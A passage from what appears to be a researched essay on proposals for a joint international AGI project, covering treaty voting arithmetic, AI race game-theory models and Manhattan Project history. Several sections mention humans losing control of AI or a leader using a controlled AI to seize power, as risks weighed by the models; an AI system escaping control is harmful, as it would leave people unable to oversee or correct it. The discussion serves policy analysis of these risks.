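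Selling shares to companies increases the United States' voting power, because shares held by companies carry no votes. If companies buy *c* of the 23 percentage points, the United States holds 52 divided by (100 − *c*) of the votes.

| Who buys the 23 percent | US share of votes | Percentage points short of two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all of it | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Countries and companies buy half each | 58.8% | 7.9 |
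| Companies buy all of it | 67.5% | None |

Once companies own 22 points, the United States has two thirds of the votes and can make every major decision alone, including changes to the treaty. It may have this control from the first day, because if unsold shares carry no votes, it starts with 67.5 percent and keeps full control until other countries have bought more than one point.

It is also unclear whether the 10 percent for countries in good standing carries votes. Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, which suggests that non-members might receive their share of the profits without a vote. In that case, the United States would have 57.8 percent of the votes even if countries bought everything on sale, and it would reach two thirds if companies bought just 12 percentage points.

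Forethought's summary of the plan says that two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must also agree to any major decision. This rule would prevent all this, but the draft treaty leaves it out. Under the rule, the United States would need five partners, so the support of the four other English-speaking founders would not be enough. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could block a decision together, however little equity they held. The smaller founders' influence would depend heavily on whether negotiators included the rule.

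Forethought tentatively preferred this plan to a purely American government project, regulated private development or a project under the United Nations. The author has since become more hesitant, because AI systems that improve their own software may speed up progress less than he had feared, and because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make developers solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. If either is true, the extra time that a monopoly provides is less valuable.

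It is also unclear how much time the coalition would add to the lead. None of the other eight founders has an independent company that competes with the American leaders, so bringing them in removes few rivals. These governments would lengthen the lead mainly through their control over chip supplies. Most of the reduction in racing pressure would come from merging the American companies, which a national project could do by itself.

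### Restricting only the most dangerous capabilities

Most plans for an international project would bring all frontier development inside it. Forethought has suggested a narrower monopoly that would restrict the most dangerous capabilities and leave companies free to develop the rest. The main candidate is automated AI research, because a system that can improve AI could make every other danger arrive sooner. The plan would encourage developers to improve capabilities that help people handle risk, such as forecasting and reasoning about ethics.

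This would make the project more acceptable to companies, since they could keep most of their business. It would also weaken the incentive to race, because a company could no longer use its AI to pull far ahead in AI research. Ordinary competition for customers would continue, along with some of the pressure to release products early.

Another reason Forethought gives for slowing this stage in particular is that once AI systems can do research, far more labour will be available for safety work than now, so a month of delay then would be worth more than a month today. The author thinks such systems could do useful work even if their goals were imperfect, provided they were only about as capable as people.

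Forethought is unsure whether anyone can solve the technical problem of separating the skills used in AI research from those used in other work. Much of AI research consists of writing software, running experiments and interpreting the results. A model that does these things well for a drug company may also do them well for an AI company. If developers could not separate the skills, the project would have to forbid many useful models or permit some dangerous ones. A restriction on how models are used would be easier to write, but inspectors would then have to watch what companies did with models they already owned.

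### A halt first and a project later

MAGIC would introduce the moratorium and the laboratory together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead puts the halt first and allows for decades to pass before any project begins.

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which could admit other powerful states. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal everywhere, and those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025).

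Members would also forbid some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 10^24 after a little over four years, and a fixed limit on computing would no longer prevent its training. They acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

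The conditions for lifting the restrictions might include several years of success in solving alignment problems, expert consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. The halt would already have stopped the race by then, and the project would be meant to keep it from restarting when states allowed stronger systems.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, by Lennart Finke, assesses a global project as a condition for relaxing such limits. Finke treats the project as a necessary condition in the Scher proposal, which is a little stronger than the original "may include". He rates each possible condition on four points and suggests weighing them in this order:

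| Point, most important first | Rating of a global project |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: does it show that the risk has fallen? | Medium |
| Sovereignty: do states keep their freedom of action? | Low |
| Verifiability: can everyone tell when states have met it? | High |
| Precedent: has something similar worked before? | Low |

A global project's main strength is that everyone could see that it existed. Finke considers this less important, and the project's existence would not prove that anyone had learned to build safe AI. Finke also warns that companies would work hard to meet any condition that let them resume, whatever its purpose. They might therefore support a project in name only. If the treaty required a particular country to join the project, that country could keep the limits in force for everyone by refusing.

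The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but the objection about accuracy does not depend on them. Finke leaves a global project out of his recommendation. He proposes that the limits run for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions under which further development would be safe. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or end them. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier datacentre has taken so far.

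### Two projects called CERN for AI

Brundage's coalition would first build datacentres secure enough to withstand the most determined spying by the most capable states. Joint safety research would come next, and the companies would test each other's systems. They would combine computing power, engineers and technical secrets to build much stronger AI only after these steps, and would then distribute its benefits around the world.

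This order reduces the risk of theft, but the companies would still be competing during the early stages. Brundage also expects progress to accelerate when they pool their resources, as computing moves from safety research to capabilities and each company learns what the others know. He argues that the project would by then be far enough ahead to stop, and that no smaller developer could catch up by cutting corners. He accepts that capable outsiders would limit how long it could wait.

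He wants the United States to lead, and Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the US's intelligence allies to join early, with some form of partnership with the EU. He thinks the members could not put off deciding China's role for long. He has not settled on a voting system, but suggests that decisions with higher stakes should need approval from more parties, and that people chosen at random might make some of them. One reason is that a country with a secret project could use its vote to slow the shared one while it caught up.

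The project could start with one company committing 1 percent of its computing power. A second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3 percent. Companies could also sign contracts that take effect only when enough others have signed. Both methods address a racing company's fear of being the only one to give something up. But a company that has pooled 3 percent of its computing power can still use the other 97 percent to race.

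Forethought has sketched a faster route for an emergency. When AI crossed agreed thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties. Forethought is unsure whether enforcement or the technical details would work. One month is ambitious compared with the ten months that EuroHPC, Europe's joint supercomputing programme, took to go from proposal to operation, a pace CFG considers impressive in its blueprint.

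CFG's own project would instead develop trustworthy general-purpose AI in Europe, partly to make the European economy more competitive and less dependent on American technology. National representatives would govern it. Their votes would be partly weighted by investment, and major decisions would require a weighted supermajority. Companies could advise but not vote. Full members would have access to the most sensitive models, while partial members would pay less and have more limited access. The project would publish some of its work and license other models to companies.

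In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues estimate the cost at €30 to 35 billion over three years, mostly for datacentres large enough to compete with the leading companies by 2026. At the time, Microsoft was spending $19 billion a quarter on datacentres, so the project's whole budget equalled about half a year of Microsoft's spending. Technology companies have since raised their spending sharply. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki say the project may be the EU's "last chance to catch up" with foreign developers.

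CFG does not propose to merge the American companies or to limit what anyone else may train. If the European laboratory fell short of the frontier, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would race as before. If it reached the frontier, they would have one more rival, and in Gan's model of competing laboratories, more racers mean a faster race.

The best safety argument for the project is that its research, if successful, could reduce what every developer must give up to make its systems safe. Juijn and colleagues advise Europe to pursue several neglected approaches to trustworthy AI at once instead of copying the American companies. Reddel and Pataki add that a public institution would avoid many of the pressures of serving shareholders. But Juijn and colleagues want the institute to pay for itself, which would give it a commercial reason to keep pace with the companies. A laboratory limited to safety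 research could do much of the same work with less of this pressure.

A European laboratory might still help bring about a merger. Forethought expects allies to have more influence over Washington if they can threaten to build AGI themselves. But Europe would be joining the race in the hope of ending it later, which would add competition without guaranteeing a merger.

### Inspectors before builders

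Some safety advocates argued in 2026 that governments should create an inspectorate first and set aside the idea of a joint laboratory. They believed that catastrophe could be only months or years away, and that safety suffered more from a lack of enforcement and political will than from a lack of research. They thought the politically realistic version of a "CERN for AI" was a new laboratory that would trail the leading companies and do little for safety. They thought a pause combined with a merger of those companies would do much more, but did not expect the companies' chiefs to accept this. They wanted states to agree immediately on red lines that no developer may cross, and then found a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check compliance.

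They point to the ozone treaties, in which a general agreement came first and detailed controls followed. Finke notes in his own discussion of these treaties that the first one, the Vienna Convention, placed no binding limits on emissions. Ozone loss was slow enough for states to wait, but AI is moving much faster, which weakens the comparison. Finke would therefore have restrictions in force from the beginning.

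The advocates are probably right that a new institution is easier to create than a merger. It is less clear that inspectors would relieve the pressure on safety, because companies could still race each other up to a red line. Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that such an agency would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. An article in Lawfare examines the trouble that the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart have had in Iran, Syria and Russia, and concludes that any AI inspectorate would have to allow for similar trouble.

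Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes both an agency modelled on the IAEA and a joint scientific project modelled on CERN. According to the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI*, the agency would let a country import large numbers of chips only if it signed a verifiable commitment to use them safely. The joint project would centralise frontier AI development.

Any project that bans outside training needs inspectors. MAGIC's members would have to check compliance with the moratorium, and the members of Forethought's project would have to find and examine models above the limit. Governments that built an inspectorate first would therefore lose little if they later decided on a merger. Without inspectors, the people running a joint laboratory would not know whether it still had a rival, so they could not tell how long it could safely wait.

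## What formal models of the race say about merging the racers

How long a project can wait depends on how close its nearest rival is and how badly that rival wants to win. Researchers have built mathematical models of both. These models are useful mainly for showing which mergers would reduce the danger and when racers would slow down without merging. The probabilities they produce are not forecasts, because they depend on numbers the modellers chose.

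### How the lead limits safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

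A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At enmity 0, the team does not mind who succeeds, and at enmity 1, it thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI is safe with probability *s*, and a safe AI in the leader's hands is worth 1 − *e* to the runner-up, so this option is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
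- It can overtake. To beat the leader's score with less capability, it must set its own safety just below *s* − Δ. Its own success is worth 1, so this option is worth about *s* − Δ.

The runner-up gains by overtaking the leader if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), where *s* is the leader's safety level, Δ is its lead and *e* is enmity. This simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. If the leader's safety level is above Δ/*e*, the runner-up will cut its own and win. The leader has no reason to go below Δ/*e*, because it already wins at that level. It therefore chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if its lead is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result.

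The model gives every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the runner-up's. So for a merged project, the outsider's fear of the project matters more than the project's fear of the outsider. Forethought proposes offering profits and security to countries that stay out but keep the rules, which would reduce this fear if those countries believed the offer.

### Merging two teams out of three

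Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, enmity is 1, and a merged team is only as capable as its best member.

| Situation | Leader's lead | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate teams | 0.1 | 90% |
| The top two merge | 0.4 | 60% |
| The top two merge and the outsider speeds up to 0.8 | 0.1 | 90% |
| All three merge | No rival | 0% |

The merger helps because it removes the runner-up. If the third team merged with either of the others instead, the leader would still face a rival at 0.8 and the chance of disaster would stay at 90 percent. Pooling staff and chips could help further. If it raised the merged top two to 1.1, their lead would be 0.6 and the chance of disaster would be 40 percent.

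The zero in the last row is built into the model, which assumes that a team without rivals gains nothing by cutting precautions and that any team can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough.

In this model a team's capability is fixed, so the outsider's acceleration has to be added as an assumption. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that losing ground makes players less careful. The experimental race was short and stylised, and the researchers found the effect of race position while exploring their data, not by testing a prediction made in advance. The finding makes the third row more plausible but doesn't show how much faster a real government could go.

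Lower enmity reduces the risk of disaster more when the lead is large. If the outsider's enmity were 0.5, the risk would fall from 90 to 80 percent with three separate teams, and from 60 to 20 percent after the top two merged.

AI companies could lower enmity without merging by adopting a windfall clause, a promise to share extreme profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) starts from the same model. With three teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and enmity at 1, the leader's safety averages 25 percent. Merging the top two teams raises it to 50 percent, and halving enmity instead raises it to 47 percent. But rivals have to believe the promise, and a company or state that had just won the race might be able to break it.

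### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average danger when teams know only their own capabilities, and when they do not know even those. The importance of capability depends on µ, the top of the range from which each team draws its capability. A high µ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

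| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

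In the model, the race is safest when no team knows where it stands. A leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, and a team without that knowledge has no such reason to cut them. This result does not necessarily favour a secret project, because it assumes that each team chooses its level of safety once and never changes it.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. If firms can hide their progress for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Real developers make decisions repeatedly, so this model is the better guide to the effects of openness.

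In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether two competing firms need to merge to avoid racing depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety research. At high risk, both firms keep pace with safety research out of self-interest. At intermediate risk, they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. At low risk, they race. Below a certain level of risk, both firms earn more by racing than by holding back, so an owner of both would race too. The firms count only their own lost profits, so a risk that is low for them could still be unacceptable to the public.

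In Gan's model, a full merger could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan took as an input from a published scenario. If they follow a common rule that serves their joint interest, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. A merged company run for the same owners would have much the same reason to slow down. Requiring each racing laboratory to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers the chance only to 54 percent.

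Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace without merging if they all published their discoveries about capabilities immediately, because none could then get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and what they do publish also reaches foreign rivals.

### Four worlds for two states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states that each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. Four variables determine what they do:

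- The capability gap is the frontrunner's advantage over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning safely, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. It can be greater than 1, whereas Armstrong's teams never rate a disaster as worse than the victory of a rival they hate.
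- Technological uncertainty reflects how unsure the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence. When it is high, a lead is less likely to decide the outcome.

In the model, a state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and none if it paused. The 15 percent is loosely based on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31 percent. Both surveys asked about advanced AI in general, so they don't measure how much of the danger comes from racing.

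Roussel and colleagues call the pause a moratorium and do not model a joint project. But a state that pauses can still win in their equations, so pausing amounts to developing slowly and carefully, which is also the purpose of a joint project. The last column of the table extends their four "strategic worlds" to a joint project.

| World | What the states do | Role of a joint project |
|---|---|---|
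| Safe Harmony | Both pause out of self-interest | Not needed to stop the race |
| Trust | Both pause if they trust each other, and otherwise both race | Helpful as a way to build trust |
| Preemption | Both race, even if they expect ruin | Needed, unless something else changes the incentives |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | Unstable, because the laggard gains by leaving |

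According to the formulas in the paper's appendix, two equally capable states with a winner's advantage of 1 and fairly low uncertainty (0.1) both race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, they are in the Trust world, and above 8.9 times they are in Safe Harmony.

A joint project could help in the Preemption world by sharing the prize. If sharing reduced the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7, the states would move from the Preemption world to the Trust world once a catastrophe was 0.8 times as bad as a safe win is good. They would still need to check on each other, because in the Trust world each state races if it thinks the other will.

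A partial merger can make catastrophe more likely if the states were not already racing. Suppose that a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good, and that two equal states trust each other and pause. One of them then merges its companies into a national project and gains an advantage of 0.2. This puts them in the Subversion world, where the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races because the frontrunner's caution gives it a chance to win. The laggard wins about 38 percent of the time, and the overall chance of catastrophe rises from zero to about 6 percent. If the states had been racing before the merger, the chance would have fallen from 15 percent to 6.

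Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see uncontrolled superintelligence as very harmful, which would make a pause more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023. But a government loses little by signing a declaration, so its signature is weak evidence of whether it would give up a lead.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

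In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Promises and inspections can end a trust dilemma, but ending a prisoner's dilemma requires changing what the racers stand to gain, for example by merging them.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They accept the main premise for racing, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded, losing control of so powerful a system would threaten the state that built it, and whoever controlled it could overpower the state's own institutions. Even a likely winner should therefore prefer that nobody races.

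Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification would be enough. They add that a superintelligence project would need huge datacentres, which other states could observe without seeing much else of military value.

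In another, less encouraging example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it. It considers losing control and China building superintelligence equally bad, so it goes ahead. To hold back, it would need to be more than 90 percent sure that China would too. How reliable inspections must be therefore depends heavily on how much a state thinks it gives up by waiting.

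Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give an exact condition for when a race between two equal countries is a prisoner's dilemma. Being first is worth *A*, being second is worth *B*, and both countries lose *c* if either accelerates. A cautious country has a probability *x*, below one half, of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) before subtracting *c*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than *c*, and mutual caution is stable if it is less.

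A project that shares its benefits raises *B*. Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 4, *x* is 0.2 and *c* is 1. A country that accelerates alone gains 1.8, so both accelerate. If sharing raised *B* to 8, the gain would fall to 0.6 and both could safely hold back. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries agree about the risks and rewards, but a government that thought the danger was exaggerated would still accelerate.

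The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how likely disaster has to be before a state prefers restraint, given that its rival has agreed not to build superintelligence. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the chance of disaster has to exceed 50 percent. If disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1 percent. One reader replied that a leader who hoped superintelligence would save him from dying of old age might put a much higher value on winning.

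*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* comes to the opposite conclusion, that the size of the disaster makes no difference to the race. The payoffs in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) show why. If the leader's AI fails, the leader and the follower both suffer, so that harm appears in both payoffs. It cancels out when a racer compares leading with following, and only the prize and the cost of investment affect the racer's choice.

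The two conclusions differ because the models give the racers different choices. In the preemption model, somebody will build AGI, so each racer decides only whether to be first. In a trust dilemma, the racers can also all wait, and then the size of the disaster matters a great deal. Merging all the racers would create the option to wait by letting a single project decide. After a partial merger, outsiders could still build AGI if the project waited.

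### Whether winning brings domination

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race would dominate the losers. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume, then revise them in three steps.

| Payoffs to one state | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the other races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
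| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first revision of the payoffs leaves the race a prisoner's dilemma, because a state still gains by racing while its rival holds back. That gain disappears only when they lower the value of winning. With the final payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the one-in-three figure is not an estimate.

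They first doubt that a leader could get far enough ahead. AI may improve gradually, in which case a system would dominate its rivals only if it were many steps ahead of them. Such a lead is hard to build, because catching up is usually easier than pushing ahead and a rival can train its own model on the answers of the leader's model. A state can also steal the leader's model weights. A widely used ranking has five levels of security, and AI companies generally reach about the second or third, while only the fifth would stop a determined attack by a leading state. A state that feared domination could also sabotage the leader's datacentres.

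One objection is that AI may soon improve itself so quickly that a small lead becomes a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that such rapid progress would also make humans more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no state would dominate. They accept that none of these arguments is conclusive.

If they are right, racing pressure is weaker and a merger is less needed. A partial merger would also gain less time, because theft and imitation would erode its lead. If they are wrong, outsiders have more reason to fear being left behind, and so more reason to race or attack in response to a partial merger.

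### What the models assume away

Most of these models let an outsider speed up or slow down, but not attack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage to a simple game between the United States and China. Both sides would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the game includes growing risks such as misuse and loss of control.

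The models also treat a merged project as one team with one aim. In the three-team example, the benefit of merging depends heavily on this assumption. If bureaucracy reduces the merged top two's capability to 0.7, from the 0.9 that the better team had alone, they lead the outsider by only 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If their capability falls below 0.6, merging is worse than not merging.

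Rivalry can also survive a complete merger. Suppose all three teams join but remain separate divisions, and the best two, at 0.9 and 0.8, still compete to finish first. Even if their enmity is only 0.2, the leading division's safety is the 0.1 gap between them divided by 0.2, or 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent instead of zero. To get the full benefit of merging, the project's managers would have to stop divisions from gaining by skimping on safety.

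Even a careful team can make mistakes. If the best available precautions still fail one time in ten, the chance of disaster is 10 percent after a complete merger and 64 percent, instead of 60, after a merger of the top two teams. With more time, the project might find better precautions, but Armstrong's model leaves out this effect. The models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh do let safety knowledge grow over time, but at rates that have to be assumed.

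Armstrong's model does not treat capture as a disaster, so a merged project whose leader used a perfectly controlled AI to seize power would count as a success. Katzke and Futerman, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, include such a seizure among the dangers of a race. But their payoff tables compare only racing with holding back, so they do not show whether a merger would make capture more likely.

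## What the atomic bomb project and the Baruch Plan show

The modellers had to assume how a merged project would behave once it was free of racing pressure, but the early history of the atomic bomb offers two real cases. The Manhattan Project continued after its one feared rival had dropped out, so it is evidence about how a single project behaves when a race ends. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put the world's dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Governments never created that body, so the plan is evidence of how hard it is to found a global project, but not of how one would behave.

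### A project under one general

American officials believed in early 1943 that they were in a desperate race with Germany, as Jones recounts in *Manhattan* (1985), the US Army's official history. Britain had started a bomb programme before the United States. It later paused the work for lack of resources and sent its experts to join the Americans as junior partners, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). President Franklin Roosevelt authorised the American project in December 1941, and its scientists exploded a test bomb in July 1945. *Exploring American Histories*, a textbook, gives the cost as $3 billion, though the usual figure is about $2 billion. Thousands of people worked at sites including Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, where they made the nuclear explosives, and Los Alamos, New Mexico, where they designed the bombs.

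General Leslie Groves ran the project for the Army, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos under him. Groves also headed the group that picked Japanese targets, according to *The Manhattan Project*. Few outsiders could question him, since even Harry Truman did not know about the project until he became president in April 1945. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, then formed a committee to advise on nuclear policy but did not tell Congress about it, according to Byers in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (2002).

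### Caution without a competitor

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned his colleagues that a bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The heat from that fusion might set off more fusion until the whole atmosphere burned. Oppenheimer consulted Arthur Compton, who led the project's laboratory in Chicago, and Compton later recalled that they agreed more experiments were needed. Hans Bethe, the head of theory at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance was very low. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse by the time the bomb was tested, as Wiescher and Langanke explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024).

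Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a classified report a year after the test. They compared the rate at which fusion would heat the air with the rate at which the hot air would lose energy as X-rays. The fire could spread only if the heating was faster, and they found that the losses were always greater, even though they had deliberately made fusion easy in their calculation. The margin narrowed at higher temperatures, so the result was less reassuring for the much larger bombs that Teller wanted to build. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge finally measured the reaction with an accelerator built for the purpose and found it even less likely than Teller had assumed. Alexander Zucker, one of those physicists, said that for security reasons nobody told him directly why the data mattered.

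The project's scientists took a remote risk to all life seriously and correctly concluded that the test would not cause such a disaster. But Groves did not wait for the experiments that Oppenheimer and Compton had wanted. Fear of a German bomb cannot explain this, because Germany had surrendered two months before the test. The physicists had a theory good enough to calculate an upper limit on the danger. AI developers have no such theory for systems much stronger than today's, so proceeding on calculation alone would be riskier for them.

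The treatment of workers is less informative. An accident at Los Alamos exposed the physicist Joseph Rotblat to 150 rads of radiation and left him severely ill for days, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. One accident does not show whether the project was more or less careful than a competing laboratory would have been.

### After the German threat faded

British scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1994). They made no great effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not accept what they did hear. Groves was not convinced until about the start of December 1944, after an Allied intelligence mission had found conclusive proof. Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, gives this date in a comment on Wellerstein's *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, and adds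 that Groves tried to limit the news to keep the scientists working. Groves was responsible for the project's speed and also controlled what his staff knew about the German program. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal to keep an AGI project's intelligence office independent of its developers would guard against this conflict of interest.

In March 1945, by his own record, Groves agreed with the under secretary of war that Germany's defeat "would remove the race element from the picture" but would not remove the need to go ahead. He also warned that flinching from using the bomb would ruin the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. By the next month Groves had new reasons for haste. He wrote in his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the bomb should shorten the war, and that the United States would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic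 weapons.

Byers shows from the documents that Germany's surrender in May had little effect on the plans to drop the bomb. The staff at Los Alamos were working under time pressure, and few asked whether they should continue. The Chicago laboratory had finished most of its share of the work, and scientists there found time to discuss the consequences. In June seven of them wrote a report urging the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before any attack on Japan. Compton passed on the report with a covering note that wrongly claimed they had ignored two important considerations, and the government's scientific advisers rejected the proposal within days.

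Rotblat had left on Christmas Eve 1944. He had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb, and in March of that year he had been shocked to hear Groves say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In *Rotblat Account*, he gives several reasons why others stayed:

- Many wanted to see whether their calculations were right.
- Some hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan.
- Some feared for their careers.
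- Most had no moral objection and left such decisions to others.

The intelligence chief at Los Alamos conceded that his file accusing Rotblat of spying was worthless, but still forbade Rotblat to tell colleagues why he was leaving. Wellerstein reports a less heroic version from Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, who argues that the British pushed him out. Rotblat was a Polish citizen, and the British wanted only Britons in their delegation because of a dispute with Groves over foreign scientists. In either version, almost everyone else kept working on the bomb.

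This is good evidence that removing a rival does not by itself make a project slow down. The evidence is weaker because the United States was still at war with Japan. Thousands of soldiers were dying, which gave the project a reason to hurry that a peacetime AGI project would not have. Still, nobody with authority seems to have treated the end of the German threat as a reason to reconsider. The writer Gwern, in a comment reprinted by Obsolete, argues that the project's leaders should have asked at that point what they would do after winning, since an American bomb was bound to make the Soviet Union want one.

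### Four years of monopoly

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. In September 1944, two of Roosevelt's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had said that other countries could catch up within four years. Most officials expected a longer lead because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and precise machinery. Many were so confident that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests, as Zaidi and Dafoe report. An AGI project that underestimated its rivals in this way could spend more time on safety than its lead allowed.

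Some of the secrets got out through allies and official publications. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, passed information from the project to the Soviet Union. The US government published an account of the bomb, the Smyth Report, within a week of Hiroshima. Groves supported publication to justify the project's cost and to set limits on what staff could say in public. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies. It is hard to say how many months this saved the Soviet Union, because its engineers still had to build reactors and separate uranium on a huge scale.

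*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord points to Soviet spying and expects that key ideas would leak even with security as strict as that of Los Alamos, so rivals would stay close behind. A project that left its safety work until just before it reached powerful AI would then have very little time to do it.

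The United States expanded its arsenal during its monopoly, from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, and the Soviet test spurred it to develop the far stronger hydrogen bomb. Several American generals favoured a preventive attack on the Soviet Union while the lead lasted, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a pacifist by reputation, called for the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute American restraint largely to a public tired of war, and partly to overconfidence about the lead. Better intelligence on Soviet progress might have made an attack more likely, which suggests that a clearer view of rivals will not always make a leading project calmer.

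### An international owner for dangerous work

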